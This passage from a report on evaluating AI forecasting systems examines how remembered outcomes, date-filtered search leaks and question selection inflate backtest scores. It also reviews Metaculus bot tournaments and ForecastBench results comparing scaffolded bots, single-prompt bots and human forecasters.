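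Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps even with simple factual questions that need no logic. Part of the effect comes from extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A larger part comes from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. When they turned reasoning off and gave the model a short list of facts from its reasoning, leaving out any that gave the answer, it recovered most of the benefit.

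Base-rate and decomposition steps often have the model write such a list. On the NATO question, a forecaster in January 2023 would sensibly ask whether Turkey's parliament has ratified the new membership. For a model trained in 2025, that sub-question is also a strong cue to recall that Finland joined. The scaffold would score better than the plain prompt, and its explanation would look like careful decomposition.

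The evidence that this happens in forecasting is mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning without the instruction to forget made scores worse on old questions and better on new ones, so a backtest on old questions would have made the reasoning prompt look worse than it was. They suggest that the model can rely on memory when it answers directly, and that reasoning disrupts this. With the instruction, reasoning made little difference. Asai and colleagues' GPT-4o result suggests a bias in the opposite direction. The direction probably depends on the model and the prompt. None of these experiments tested a full scaffold with base rates or sub-questions.

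A developer can avoid the problem by comparing the scaffold and the plain prompt on questions that resolved after the model's release. Schoenegger and colleagues' prompt studies and AuditForecast's live test avoid it. The ablations of BLF and the AIA Forecaster were backtests, so their results depend on the accuracy of the underlying models' stated training cutoffs.

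## Answers that leak through search results and question sets

A developer can rule out remembered answers by testing a model only on events after its release. But most scaffolds search the web, and a backtest runs weeks or years after the forecast date, when the answer is already online. To guard against this, developers usually ask the search engine for pages from before the forecast date, for example with Google's "before:" operator.

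This precaution is weak because a search engine gives each web address a single date, while the content at that address can change. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, give the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past prices for Apple shares. The page passes the filter because its recorded date is old, but its table runs up to the present, so a model forecasting Apple's high for a particular day can read it there.

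### An audit of two search engines

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such leaks are. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They ran the queries on Google, allowing only pages from before the day the question opened, and downloaded about 100 pages per question. They also searched DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B then read all 73,000 pages and scored each from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (later information that gives the answer).

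About a third of the pages contained later information. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at each level or worse.

| Worst page found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic, but no help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These figures could be somewhat too high. Two people scored 134 of the pages, and the model's scores matched theirs 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. That is decent agreement on single pages, but one wrongly flagged page is enough to mark a whole question as leaking. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, it would mark 39% of leak-free questions as leaking. A check of 134 pages can't rule out an error rate that low.

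Older questions had more contaminated pages, since the pages have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. But recent questions don't seem less likely to have a page with the answer, which is the most serious kind of leak. Judging by the number of pages, about 225 of the questions opened in 2025, and at least 93 of those, again 41%, had such a page.

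### How later facts get past the filter

The simplest way for an answer to leak is through an old page that someone has updated. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017, and its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.

An unchanged article can also leak the answer, because websites put new material around it. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article with nothing recent in its text. But a list of related articles next to it included a snippet about a launch in December 2023, which reveals the answer.

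A page can also leak an answer by omission. For an October 2021 question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline lists no war, so a model can infer that there wasn't one. El Lahib and colleagues never scored such pages above 3, because an omission isn't proof.

The fourth mechanism is a wrong date on the page. For a question from November 2021 about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one search result listed 2020 as its last update, but its text mentioned that Finland joined in 2023. Some developers also check the date on each page after the search engine filters by date, but this page would pass both checks.

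### What leaked pages do to a score

El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much the leaks help. They used the 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 that had at least one answer page on Google. These questions were too recent for GPT-OSS-120B to have learned the outcomes in training. It forecast each question several times with different sets of pages, using a prompt almost identical to the one in Metaculus's single-prompt bots.

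| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints, major clues and answers | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Major clues and answers | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Answers only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

More than 70 pages without leaked answers did not improve the model's forecasts, which scored about as well as always answering 50%, but fewer than five pages that leaked the answers cut its Brier score (lower is better) by more than half.

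The true effect could be smaller or larger than measured. It could be smaller because a real scaffold would find the leaked pages mixed in with dozens of clean ones and might miss them. The judging model was also given each outcome when it scored the pages, so it may have favoured pages that happened to point the right way. The effect could be larger because the forecasting prompt said that the criteria for a Yes "have not yet been satisfied", which probably led the model to discount some pages that plainly gave the answer.

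A separate experiment suggests that the estimate is about right. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, has a search service that returns web content as it stood on a chosen date. The paper tests this service by having a model forecast 150 resolved Polymarket questions. With the dated snapshots, the model scored level with the market price. With only a filter on publication dates, it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score. In the audit, 41% of questions leaked the answer, and multiplying that share by the gain of 0.134 on each gives nearly the same figure, 0.055. The questions and probably the models were different, so the close agreement is partly luck.

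### How extra searching can pass for skill

A leak is especially awkward for anyone testing a scaffold, because many scaffolds search more than the plain prompt they are compared with. The false gain is

increase in the share of questions with leaked pages × (clean Brier score − leaked Brier score)

If a scaffold's extra searches raise that share by 10 percentage points, the average Brier score improves by 0.10 × (0.242 − 0.108) = 0.013 without any gain in skill. The best prompts in Schoenegger and colleagues' studies improved the score by 0.011 to 0.014.

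This assumes that the newly leaking questions are as hard as the 93 in the test. Easier questions have less error for a leak to remove. If leaked pages still remove 55% of the error, a system with a Brier score of 0.14 without leaks would improve by 0.008. That is still close to most of the gains measured for base rates, sub-questions and averaging. Alur and colleagues got an improvement of 0.0034 from agentic search. Five extra leaking questions in every hundred would be enough to produce it, although their audit put leaks at only about 1.65% of search results.

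Reading more search results can easily raise the share of questions with a leaked answer by 10 points. In the audit, 41% of questions had an answer page, and these 93 questions averaged 2.6 answer pages among roughly 100 results. If those pages are scattered at random, a model that reads 10 results with a plain prompt finds at least one on about 24% of these questions, and a model that reads 30 with a scaffold does so on about 60%. Across all the audited questions, the share with a leaked answer therefore rises from 10% to 25%. If each of the 93 questions had only one answer page, the share would still rise by 8 points.

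Decomposition could worsen leakage because its sub-questions are often about the events that settle the main question, and searches for those events are more likely to bring up a page that reports the outcome.

LEAP's tests avoided this problem by giving the scaffold and the plain prompt the same documents. A scaffold can still produce a false gain if it has the model read each document carefully, because the model is then more likely to notice a leaked sentence.

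### Rankings that know the future

Even if a developer deleted every sentence written after the forecast date, the search engine would still rank the remaining pages with today's software, links and reading habits, which can reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues, gives several examples. When they searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, the top results were about US politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. The date was not so strongly associated with American elections until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 brought up the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and one for "Yamal" in early 2022 found a fan forum discussing a 14-year-old footballer who has since become a star. For comparison, they searched for "June 18", an ordinary date,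 and the results looked unbiased.

The writer Gwern Branwen explained in 2024 why this matters for forecasting. If Israel did attack Iran, earlier articles that predicted an attack get more links and readers, while those that dismissed it drop in the rankings or disappear. A model that reads the top ten results then sees mostly the articles that turned out to be right, even though all of them are correctly dated.

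Paleka and colleagues say they strongly suspect this kind of bias but can't confirm it, and nobody has measured how much it improves a Brier score. The nearest measurement is a matched-pair test in *OWE-Bench*, which found that search slightly favoured research papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff. The effect was about as large with dated snapshots as with live search. It may not be as small for news about a possible war, which is very different from technical papers.

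### Question sets that give away the answer

The choice of questions can also leak outcomes, even to a model that can't recall them or search for them. A developer who builds a backtest in 2025 uses questions that have already resolved. Suppose one is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows when the test takes place can deduce the answer.

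Paleka and colleagues found questions in published benchmarks whose inclusion reveals the answer. Halawi and colleagues' dataset covers questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and one of them was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could only have resolved so early if the answer was Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset have this flaw, as do at least 10% of those in another dataset, PROPHET.

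Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because the news covers things that happen. Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates its questions this way, asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are like this. They also trained a small language model from 2021 on the benchmark's earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without any documents. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, the same method reached only 55%.

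Leaks of this kind can make a scaffold look worse than it is. The base rate for a body being in that trash can is practically zero, but the dataset's answer is Yes. A model that starts from base rates does very badly on such questions, and one that guesses what a reporter would write about does well. Developers therefore can't use this type of benchmark to judge whether a base-rate step is worth having.

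The fix is to keep only questions whose answer, whatever it turned out to be, could have been known by the time of the test. This shrinks the set and removes all long-range questions.

### The dispute over superhuman forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it did better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. The bot was a light scaffold around GPT-4o. Its prompt told the model to write search queries, summarise the articles, weigh reasons for and against, correct for sensational news coverage, then check its first probability.

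The evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, in which the bot was 87.7% accurate and the Metaculus crowd was 87.0% accurate. The stated margin of error was 1.4 points, so the result is a tie. To keep out later information, the team assumed that GPT-4o's training data stopped in October 2023 and gave the bot only articles from before a certain date.

Readers challenged both assumptions within days. On the forum LessWrong, where the announcement was titled *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one commenter tried a search based on an example question about an Israeli attack on Iran before May 2024. With results limited to before October 2023, Google's top result was an article from August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The article's date tags also gave 2022. The commenter later confirmed that the bot's code looks for tags showing when a page was last updated, but doubted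 that those tags are reliable. That doubt seems reasonable, given the page in El Lahib's audit that mentioned 2023 even though its listed last update was in 2020.

The model may also have learned some answers in training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reported that GPT-4o seemed to have information about a November 2023 earthquake.

The most damaging evidence was a failed replication by Danny Halawi, who had built a competing system. Halawi ran the team's code, including its prompts and search, on 324 questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. One commenter reasonably wanted someone else to check such a poor result, but a gap of 0.054 on 324 questions is hard to attribute to chance. The replication used the same search method, so leaked pages should have helped on the new questions too if they had been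 the main reason for the original tie. Remembered outcomes or an unrepresentative set of 177 questions seem to explain the difference better.

FutureSearch also objected, in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, that the bot beat the crowd only after a formula had adjusted its probabilities, and that nobody had applied the same formula to the crowd's. FutureSearch sells forecasts and declared this conflict of interest. It criticised three other papers from 2024 in the same article. In one, the researchers compared Manifold prices from 15 April with model forecasts made at some later date, and relied on Google's date range to exclude later information.

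The bot's developers made some concessions on wording. Their website described "a superhuman AI forecasting bot", while the forum versions described only "an AI forecasting bot". They explained that by superhuman they meant about as accurate as the crowd, much as people call image classifiers superhuman on one dataset even though small changes to a picture can fool them. One of the report's authors said the team had screened for leaks more thoroughly than critics assumed, and the group's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept defending the claim. None of this explained the failed replication. Metaculus invited Hendrycks to enter a bot in its live tournament, where leaks are impossible, and offered to pay for the model calls.

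A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming* informally compared FiveThirtyNine with ChatGPT. Both gave an 85% chance that China would land on the Moon before 2050, although ChatGPT had only a one-line prompt and no articles. Their forecasts were also similar on a few more questions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that neither FiveThirtyNine's articles nor its elaborate prompt changed its forecasts much.

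### What the safeguards cost

The dispute made date filters hard to defend, and developers have since tried stricter methods. The easiest, used by the agents in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, is to keep searching the live web but have a second model read every page first. This reviewing model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. A second review of 3,087 pages, with more reasoning, found later information in only 14 that had passed the first. The second review used the same reviewing model, though, so it would miss anything that model can't recognise as a leak.

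This reviewer also withholds pages whose date is unclear, so some legitimate evidence is lost. Paleka and colleagues point out a subtler problem, which is that filtering can bias the backtest. Suppose an article predicted that a treaty would fail, and its editors later added that the leaders had signed it. The original article would have misled the forecaster in a live test, but the filter removes it from the backtest, so the system looks better than it is.

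Chai and colleagues built a filter that is given both the question and the answer, so it can catch pages that reveal the outcome without containing a later date. Across five models on 61 questions from the FutureX benchmark, scores on a 100-point scale fell from 48–69 with the open web to 23–35 with the filter. Most of that drop must come from removing leaked answers, but some probably comes from removing good evidence because it pointed to the correct answer. For example, the filter once blocked a forecast of award nominations that was published two days before the announcement.

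A frozen archive, which holds only pages saved before the forecast date, avoids these judgments. FutureSearch built one for its Bench to the Future benchmark by collecting pages while the questions were still open. But somebody has to plan the collection in advance, and a model can't find anything outside it, which puts scaffolds that generate unusual sub-questions at a disadvantage. The ranking of search results can still leak information about the answer, because FutureSearch's system sorts them with a live Google search before dropping pages that aren't in the archive.

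*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* solves the ranking problem with an archive of 20.1 million news pages and a keyword search that uses only statistics from those older documents. Keyword search tends to find worse results than a modern engine, so this setup is safer from leaks but somewhat less realistic. The paper combines the archive with the screened web search to recover part of what the archive search misses.

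Snapshots don't guarantee clean results either. In an audit of the *OWE-Bench* service, 3 of 300 sessions searching research papers returned something that was too recent or impossible to date. That would still be much better than a date filter.

*ForecastGym* (2026) saves search results exactly as each provider returns them, before the questions resolve, and later replays them to other models. This keeps out both later facts and later search rankings. However, the saved results cover only the searches that the original agent made. A developer can use them to compare two models, or two ways of weighing the same evidence, but not to test a scaffold that would have searched for something else.

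Checking for leaks after a backtest takes less work than preventing them, because the developer only needs to have a model reread the search results. But these checks miss some leaks, and Zhang and Stadie's adjusted scores are too imprecise to judge a gain of 0.01.

A live test prevents every kind of leak, and its main drawback is the wait for results. ForecastBench, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, includes questions such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A developer who wants to know whether a new decomposition step helps with such questions may have to wait years, and by then the model will be obsolete. Each round also has different questions, so a better score this month doesn't show that the system improved.

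Comparisons with human forecasters also go out of date. Good Judgment, which employs many of the superforecasters, argues in *Not So Fast* that the statistical adjustment ForecastBench uses to compare new AI systems with its 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable every month. The point is sound, although Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter. It doesn't affect tests of scaffolds, which need no human forecasts. The developer can run the scaffold and the plain prompt on the same open questions on the same day, then compare their accuracy once the questions resolve.

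## Scaffolded and single-prompt bots in live tournaments

Metaculus's bot tournaments come close to that comparison. Outside developers enter various scaffolds, Metaculus enters its single-prompt bots, and all forecast the same open questions within the same hour and a half. But the tournaments don't control the model, the budget or the news sources, so a bot may beat the single-prompt bots because of any of these rather than its scaffold.

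### How the tournaments work

Metaculus began its series of bot tournaments in the third quarter of 2024 and later renamed it FutureEval. *FutureEval* (Metaculus, 2026) reports that developers compete for $175,000 a year, mostly in a $50,000 tournament held every four months. The field has grown quickly. Wilson and Bash counted 34 bot makers in the first quarter of 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) counted 173 bots in spring 2026, 111 of them from outside Metaculus.

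A new question opens every two hours, day and night, so developers have to automate the whole process. In spring, 56% of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and two-thirds of those resolved No. Another 31% had numeric answers, such as the average US gasoline price in April, and 13% were multiple choice. Most experiments on scaffolds cover only yes-or-no questions.

Metaculus ranks bots by their spot peer scores, which are based on the forecast that stands when the question closes. It adds these up over the season, so a bot that skips questions drops in the ranking. FutureSearch's bot answered only 51 questions and finished 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five.

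Outside developers may change their bots during a season, for instance by switching to a newer model, but Metaculus leaves its own bots unchanged until the season ends.

### A baseline with routines built in

The single-prompt bots also use some superforecaster routines, since their prompt includes instructions to state the time left, the status quo outcome and a scenario for each answer. The instructions for the two scenarios resemble the premortem prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues tested. The bots' prompt is about 30 lines long and has barely changed since 2024.

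The prompt also tells the model that the criteria for a Yes "have not yet been satisfied". That line may be more useful than it looks. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that developers have repeatedly seen bots mistake an open question for a resolved one and submit a near-certain forecast, which logarithmic scoring penalizes heavily if it is wrong.

The single-prompt bots also search for news and combine five answers, the two parts of a scaffold with the best evidence behind them. They already have a light scaffold, so a heavier one that beats them would probably have a larger lead over a model simply asked for a number.

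### The single prompt falls behind

In the first four seasons, very few scaffolded bots beat the best single-prompt bot. A single-prompt bot running GPT-4o came 4th in the third quarter of 2024, and one running o1-preview came 6th in the fourth. The o1 bot won the first quarter of 2025, and the o3 bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter.

In fall 2025, the best single-prompt bot finished 14th of 134, and a modified version with agentic search finished 10th. In spring 2026, the best single-prompt bot, which ran GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, finished 18th of 173. It was the only Metaculus bot in the top 20 that season, the first in which none made the top ten.

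The single prompt's drop from 14th to 18th is less meaningful than it sounds, because the field grew and both places are about a tenth of the way down it. The real change came between the second quarter of 2025 and the fall. These ranks also somewhat overstate how well the prompt does, because Metaculus runs it with dozens of models and the rank is that of the best one. A developer who had to pick one model in January could easily have picked a worse one.

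In the spring, the winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points per question, at least 6.2 more than the GPT-5.1 bot. The GPT-5.1 bot answered 295 questions and finished below the tenth-place bot, which collected 3,750 points in total, so it must have averaged less than 12.7 points per question.

According to its developer's published description, GreeneiBot2 runs several research processes in parallel, using a news service, two of Perplexity's research models and GPT-5's web search. Another component opens and screenshots the links that will be used to resolve the question. The bot then forecasts several times, checks that the answers fit the platform's rules and combines them. The developer describes the research and averaging in detail but mentions no base-rate step or belief updating. Metaculus relays the description but doesn't attribute the win to any part of the system.

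### Is a good scaffold worth nine months of model progress?

In fall 2025, the top five scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat Metaculus's plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer points per question. *AI Forecasting in 2026* equates this lead to about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

The size of the lead is easier to judge as a probability. If *N* bots answer a question and two of them have log scores *S*₁ and *S*₂, the difference between their peer scores is

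100 × *N*/(*N* − 1) × (*S*₁ − *S*₂)

With 134 bots the fraction is almost exactly 1, so the difference hardly depends on who else entered. A lead of 8 points is a gap of 0.08 in log score, or about 8% more probability on the true outcome. When the plain bot gave the true outcome 60%, bots that led by 5 to 11 points gave it 63–67%.

Metaculus estimates that the leading models, using its single prompt, improve by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the lead of the fifth-best of these bots equals 5.6 months of model improvement, the best bot's lead equals 12.2 months, and the midpoint of 8 points equals about nine months. The rate seems about right, since Metaculus puts the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released 18 months apart, at roughly 16 points.

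The lead is harder to interpret than the rate. Metaculus picked the five best bots after seeing the results, so part of their lead is luck. In spring, the confidence interval for a top-ten bot's average was about 8.5 points wide, and the highest of many noisy scores usually include some that are too high.

The comparison also matches models only by name, and two bots running GPT-5 can use different reasoning settings. By Metaculus's conversion of points to months, the 6.8 points that separated GPT-5.1's high and standard settings in spring equal seven and a half months of model progress. If the winning bots in fall used a higher setting than the baseline, that difference could account for much of the nine months.

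Alexander estimates that general-purpose models trail specialised forecasters by about six months, which corresponds to 5.4 points, near the bottom of Metaculus's range. Given how rough both figures are, six to nine months is a fair summary of the best systems' total lead over a plain prompt, and their scaffolds alone contribute less than that.

### Why scaffolds started to matter in fall 2025

After the fall season, Metaculus asked developers how they had built their bots and received 39 replies. In *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, grace_mclain (2026) reports that 34 of the 39 respondents used a leading model, and concludes that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference once everyone does.

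That conclusion is plausible, but it could be true even if each scaffold is worth exactly what it was a year earlier. When some entrants run a model that is 16 points worse than others', that gap hides a scaffold's 8 points. Once nearly everyone runs the same few models, scaffolds and luck account for most of the remaining differences.

Metaculus also believes that models have become better at using scaffolds. The early rankings give this some support. If elaborate scaffolds had been worth 8 points in early 2025, a few of the scaffolded bots built on leading models should have beaten the single-prompt o1 and o3 bots, and almost none did. But in the second quarter o3 was clearly the best model with a single prompt, so bots built on other models started at a disadvantage.

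### What separates good bots from bad ones

The surveys are the only evidence on which parts of a scaffold are associated with success in live competition. The fall survey compared prize winners with each other and with non-winners. For spring, Metaculus correlated 33 features with the average scores of bots that answered at least 100 questions, with about 40 bots included for most features. A correlation of +1 would mean a perfect positive relationship between a feature and scores, and 0 would mean no relationship. The table gives the most relevant features. An asterisk marks fall figures that cover only prize winners.

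| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 | Spring p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | – | +0.42 | 0.007 |
| Checked similar questions or markets | – | +0.34 | 0.031 |
| Scraped web pages | – | +0.33 | 0.032 |
| Hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 | 0.039 |
| Researched sub-questions | – | +0.24 | 0.129 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 | 0.230 |
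| Tested against community forecasts | −0.32* | +0.17 | 0.318 |
| Estimated base rates rigorously | +0.38* | +0.02 | 0.907 |
| Capped extreme forecasts | +0.48* | −0.03 | 0.853 |
| Had the model criticise its own forecast | – | −0.07 | 0.675 |
| Considered explicit scenarios | – | −0.10 | 0.518 |
| Combined several forecasts | – | −0.19 | 0.236 |
| Extremised with a formula | – | −0.30 | 0.055 |

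Calculating base rates seemed to help in fall. Among the 29 prize winners who responded, six of the top fifteen (40%) calculated them rigorously, compared with one of the bottom fourteen (7%). The correlation of +0.38 therefore depends on a handful of developers, and it disappeared in spring.

The results from the two seasons don't strictly contradict each other. With samples this small, the fall correlation is compatible with true values from about 0.02 to 0.65, and the spring correlation with values from −0.29 to +0.33. A modest benefit, with a true correlation of 0.2, would fit both results. No benefit would also fit if the fall result was slightly lucky.

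Other correlations changed just as much. Capping, which means keeping forecasts within set probability limits, had the strongest link to success among fall's winners and no link in spring. Development time showed the opposite pattern, and the correlation for testing a bot against community forecasts changed sign. Some of these changes could be because the two analyses covered different groups of bots, but a developer who copied the habits of fall's best winners would have seen little benefit in the spring figures.

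None of the 33 spring features was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. Four had uncorrected p-values below 0.05, though chance alone would produce one or two. Web scraping had a p-value of 0.032, the same as base rates among the fall winners, but the correction raised it to 0.323.

Most habits that bring in more information, such as scraping, checking related markets and researching sub-questions, correlate positively with score. Those that rework information the model already has, such as self-critique and scenarios, have correlations close to zero or slightly negative. Bots whose makers had optimised more for reasoning than for research also tended to score lower (−0.26). This pattern is loose, as bots that used the search providers Exa and Perplexity did slightly worse than those that didn't. None of the individual correlations would stay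 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Why the correlations can't settle the matter

These correlations can be misleading. Controlled tests consistently find that averaging several forecasts improves accuracy, and it would be strange if averaging did harm in a tournament, yet it had a correlation of −0.19 in the spring survey. So the survey's correlation of +0.02 for base rates is poor evidence that they are useless.

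The survey overrepresents successful bots. Metaculus required prize winners to complete it, but not other developers, and about 81% of the winners replied, compared with 19% of the others. Most of the weakest bots are therefore missing, so the benefit of a practice that turns a very poor bot into a decent one would be hard to detect in the responses.

Another problem is that the survey records only whether developers say they used a method. Metaculus points out that a technique that works when done well but is easy to do badly will have a low correlation with performance. Using base rates is an example, because a developer who picks a poor comparison class gives the same survey answer as one who picks a good one.

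Spending is the most serious confounder. In fall, winners made about 28 model calls per question on average, and non-winners made 7. The top fifteen winners spent around $1.40 per question, and the bottom half of the winners spent about $0.50. A bot that researches sub-questions has to make more searches and model calls than one that doesn't, so the spring correlation of +0.24 between researching sub-questions and score may partly reflect the extra computation. Spending was less strongly linked to score in spring, with correlations of +0.20 for calls and +0.17 for cost, but these are about as large as most of the correlations for methods.

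### What the bot makers advise

In spring, 37 developers also described what others should learn from their experience, and Metaculus used AI to sort the replies into themes. The first was that simplicity beats complexity. Others were that research quality limits accuracy and that misreading resolution criteria causes catastrophic losses. Developers disagreed about extremising. Metaculus warns that some of this advice probably rests on common misperceptions, because few developers can run controlled comparisons.

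Elaborate bots had just overtaken simple ones in the ranking, so the advice to keep things simple makes more sense as advice about avoiding failures. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in both fall and spring, traced a loss of 80 points to a single mix-up of units and a loss of about 150 points to ten missed questions. For comparison, 66 points separated ninth place from tenth in spring. Each extra step in a scaffold can introduce another such bug, while a step that improves the average forecast by 0.2 points adds only about 60 points over a season of 300 questions.

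Some developers tried methods and dropped them. One fall winner called it a mistake to have the model forecast in several personas, and said the model in the final stage was bad at being genuinely critical. Metaculus had tested personas informally, once with a bot and once on 30 questions, and found little or no improvement. Several developers reported worse results when they made fewer forecasts per question to save money. That agrees with the controlled evidence on averaging and makes the negative correlation in the spring survey look even more like an artefact.

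### Bots against professional forecasters

In most seasons, Metaculus also gives some of the questions to ten professional forecasters, chosen for their forecasting record on the site. They have three days for each question and can read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period and can't see the professionals' forecasts or comments.

Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't receive, so that it doesn't choose bots that were just lucky in the comparison. It combines each team's answers, mostly by taking the median, and computes a head-to-head score. A negative score means the professionals did better.

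| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the true outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it 49%. In spring 2026, the bots would have given it 59%. Wilson reports that the change from spring to summer is far too small to be significant.

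The professional and bot teams are close, but the evidence that they are exactly equal is weak. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, and the bots caught up by winning some of the others by wide margins. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and led by 3.5 on numeric ones, though the samples are small. In the individual rankings, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer.

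About nine months passed between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring season. At 0.9 points a month, model progress alone would have accounted for around 8 of the 19 points the bots gained. The remaining 11 could be due to better scaffolds, larger budgets or chance, and the two scores are uncertain enough that the remainder could be anything from almost zero to about 20. All ten bots on the spring team came from outside developers, so we can't tell from this series how a team of single-prompt bots would have done.

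The Metaculus Cup, in which bots compete with people on the main site, allows a cruder comparison. In spring 2026 a single-prompt bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, and 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A scaffolded bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen but describes such placings as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

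### ForecastBench's entries with and without scaffolds

ForecastBench produced a similar result a few months after the spring tournament. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from its superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. Cassi's system was also the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

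Cassi's multi-stage system is heavily scaffolded. Torchcast, a company whose three entries led the early ranking on dataset questions, also uses several agents, along with models it trained itself. So the top systems tend to have scaffolds. But the tournament leaderboard also allows fine-tuning and combinations of models, and it does not compare each system with a plain prompt on the same model.

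ForecastBench ranks models with plain prompts on a separate baseline leaderboard. The closest comparison with scaffolded systems is how long these models take to catch up. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the leading models were improving by 0.016 a year and projected that language models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Scaffolded systems reached that level in July. In November, Alexander expected general-purpose models to match top humans by the end of the year.

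At an improvement of 0.016 a year, a lead of about six months is worth about 0.008 in Brier score. Separate experiments found gains at least that large from single parts of a scaffold, such as agentic search (0.009) and research sub-questions (0.009). A full system combines several of these parts, so either their gains overlap heavily or they are smaller on ForecastBench's questions.

One reason for them to shrink is that participants see a recent market price on half of the questions. According to Dominus, 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the crowd forecasts it received. If a plain model can do respectably by copying a price, a scaffold has little room to improve on it. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether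 July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, test data lookup rather than forecasting.

The tournament results of a bot entered under Cassi's name help test the parity claim. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bot came sixth among the bots and finished behind all ten professionals in a combined ranking of individuals. Its confidence interval overlapped with most of theirs, and it may have improved by July. The professionals were forecasting in 2026, probably with AI tools, while ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024.

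### Better scaffolds or bigger budgets

The rise of scaffolded bots may have come from models becoming better at using tools and following long procedures, so that a scaffold now adds more. Alternatively, the developers who build elaborate scaffolds may also pay for more computation and newer models, and that spending may explain the rise.

Metaculus's paired tests of reasoning effort are directly relevant to the second reading. In spring, it ran eight models with the same prompt, once at the standard setting and once with more reasoning. The version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 256 times (p = 0.004). This calculation assumes the pairs are independent, but they all forecast the same questions, so a surprising outcome that happened to reward longer reasoning would have favored the version with more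 reasoning in every pair.

For three pairs, both scores are in Metaculus's top twelve or its discussion of them:

| Model | Standard | More reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
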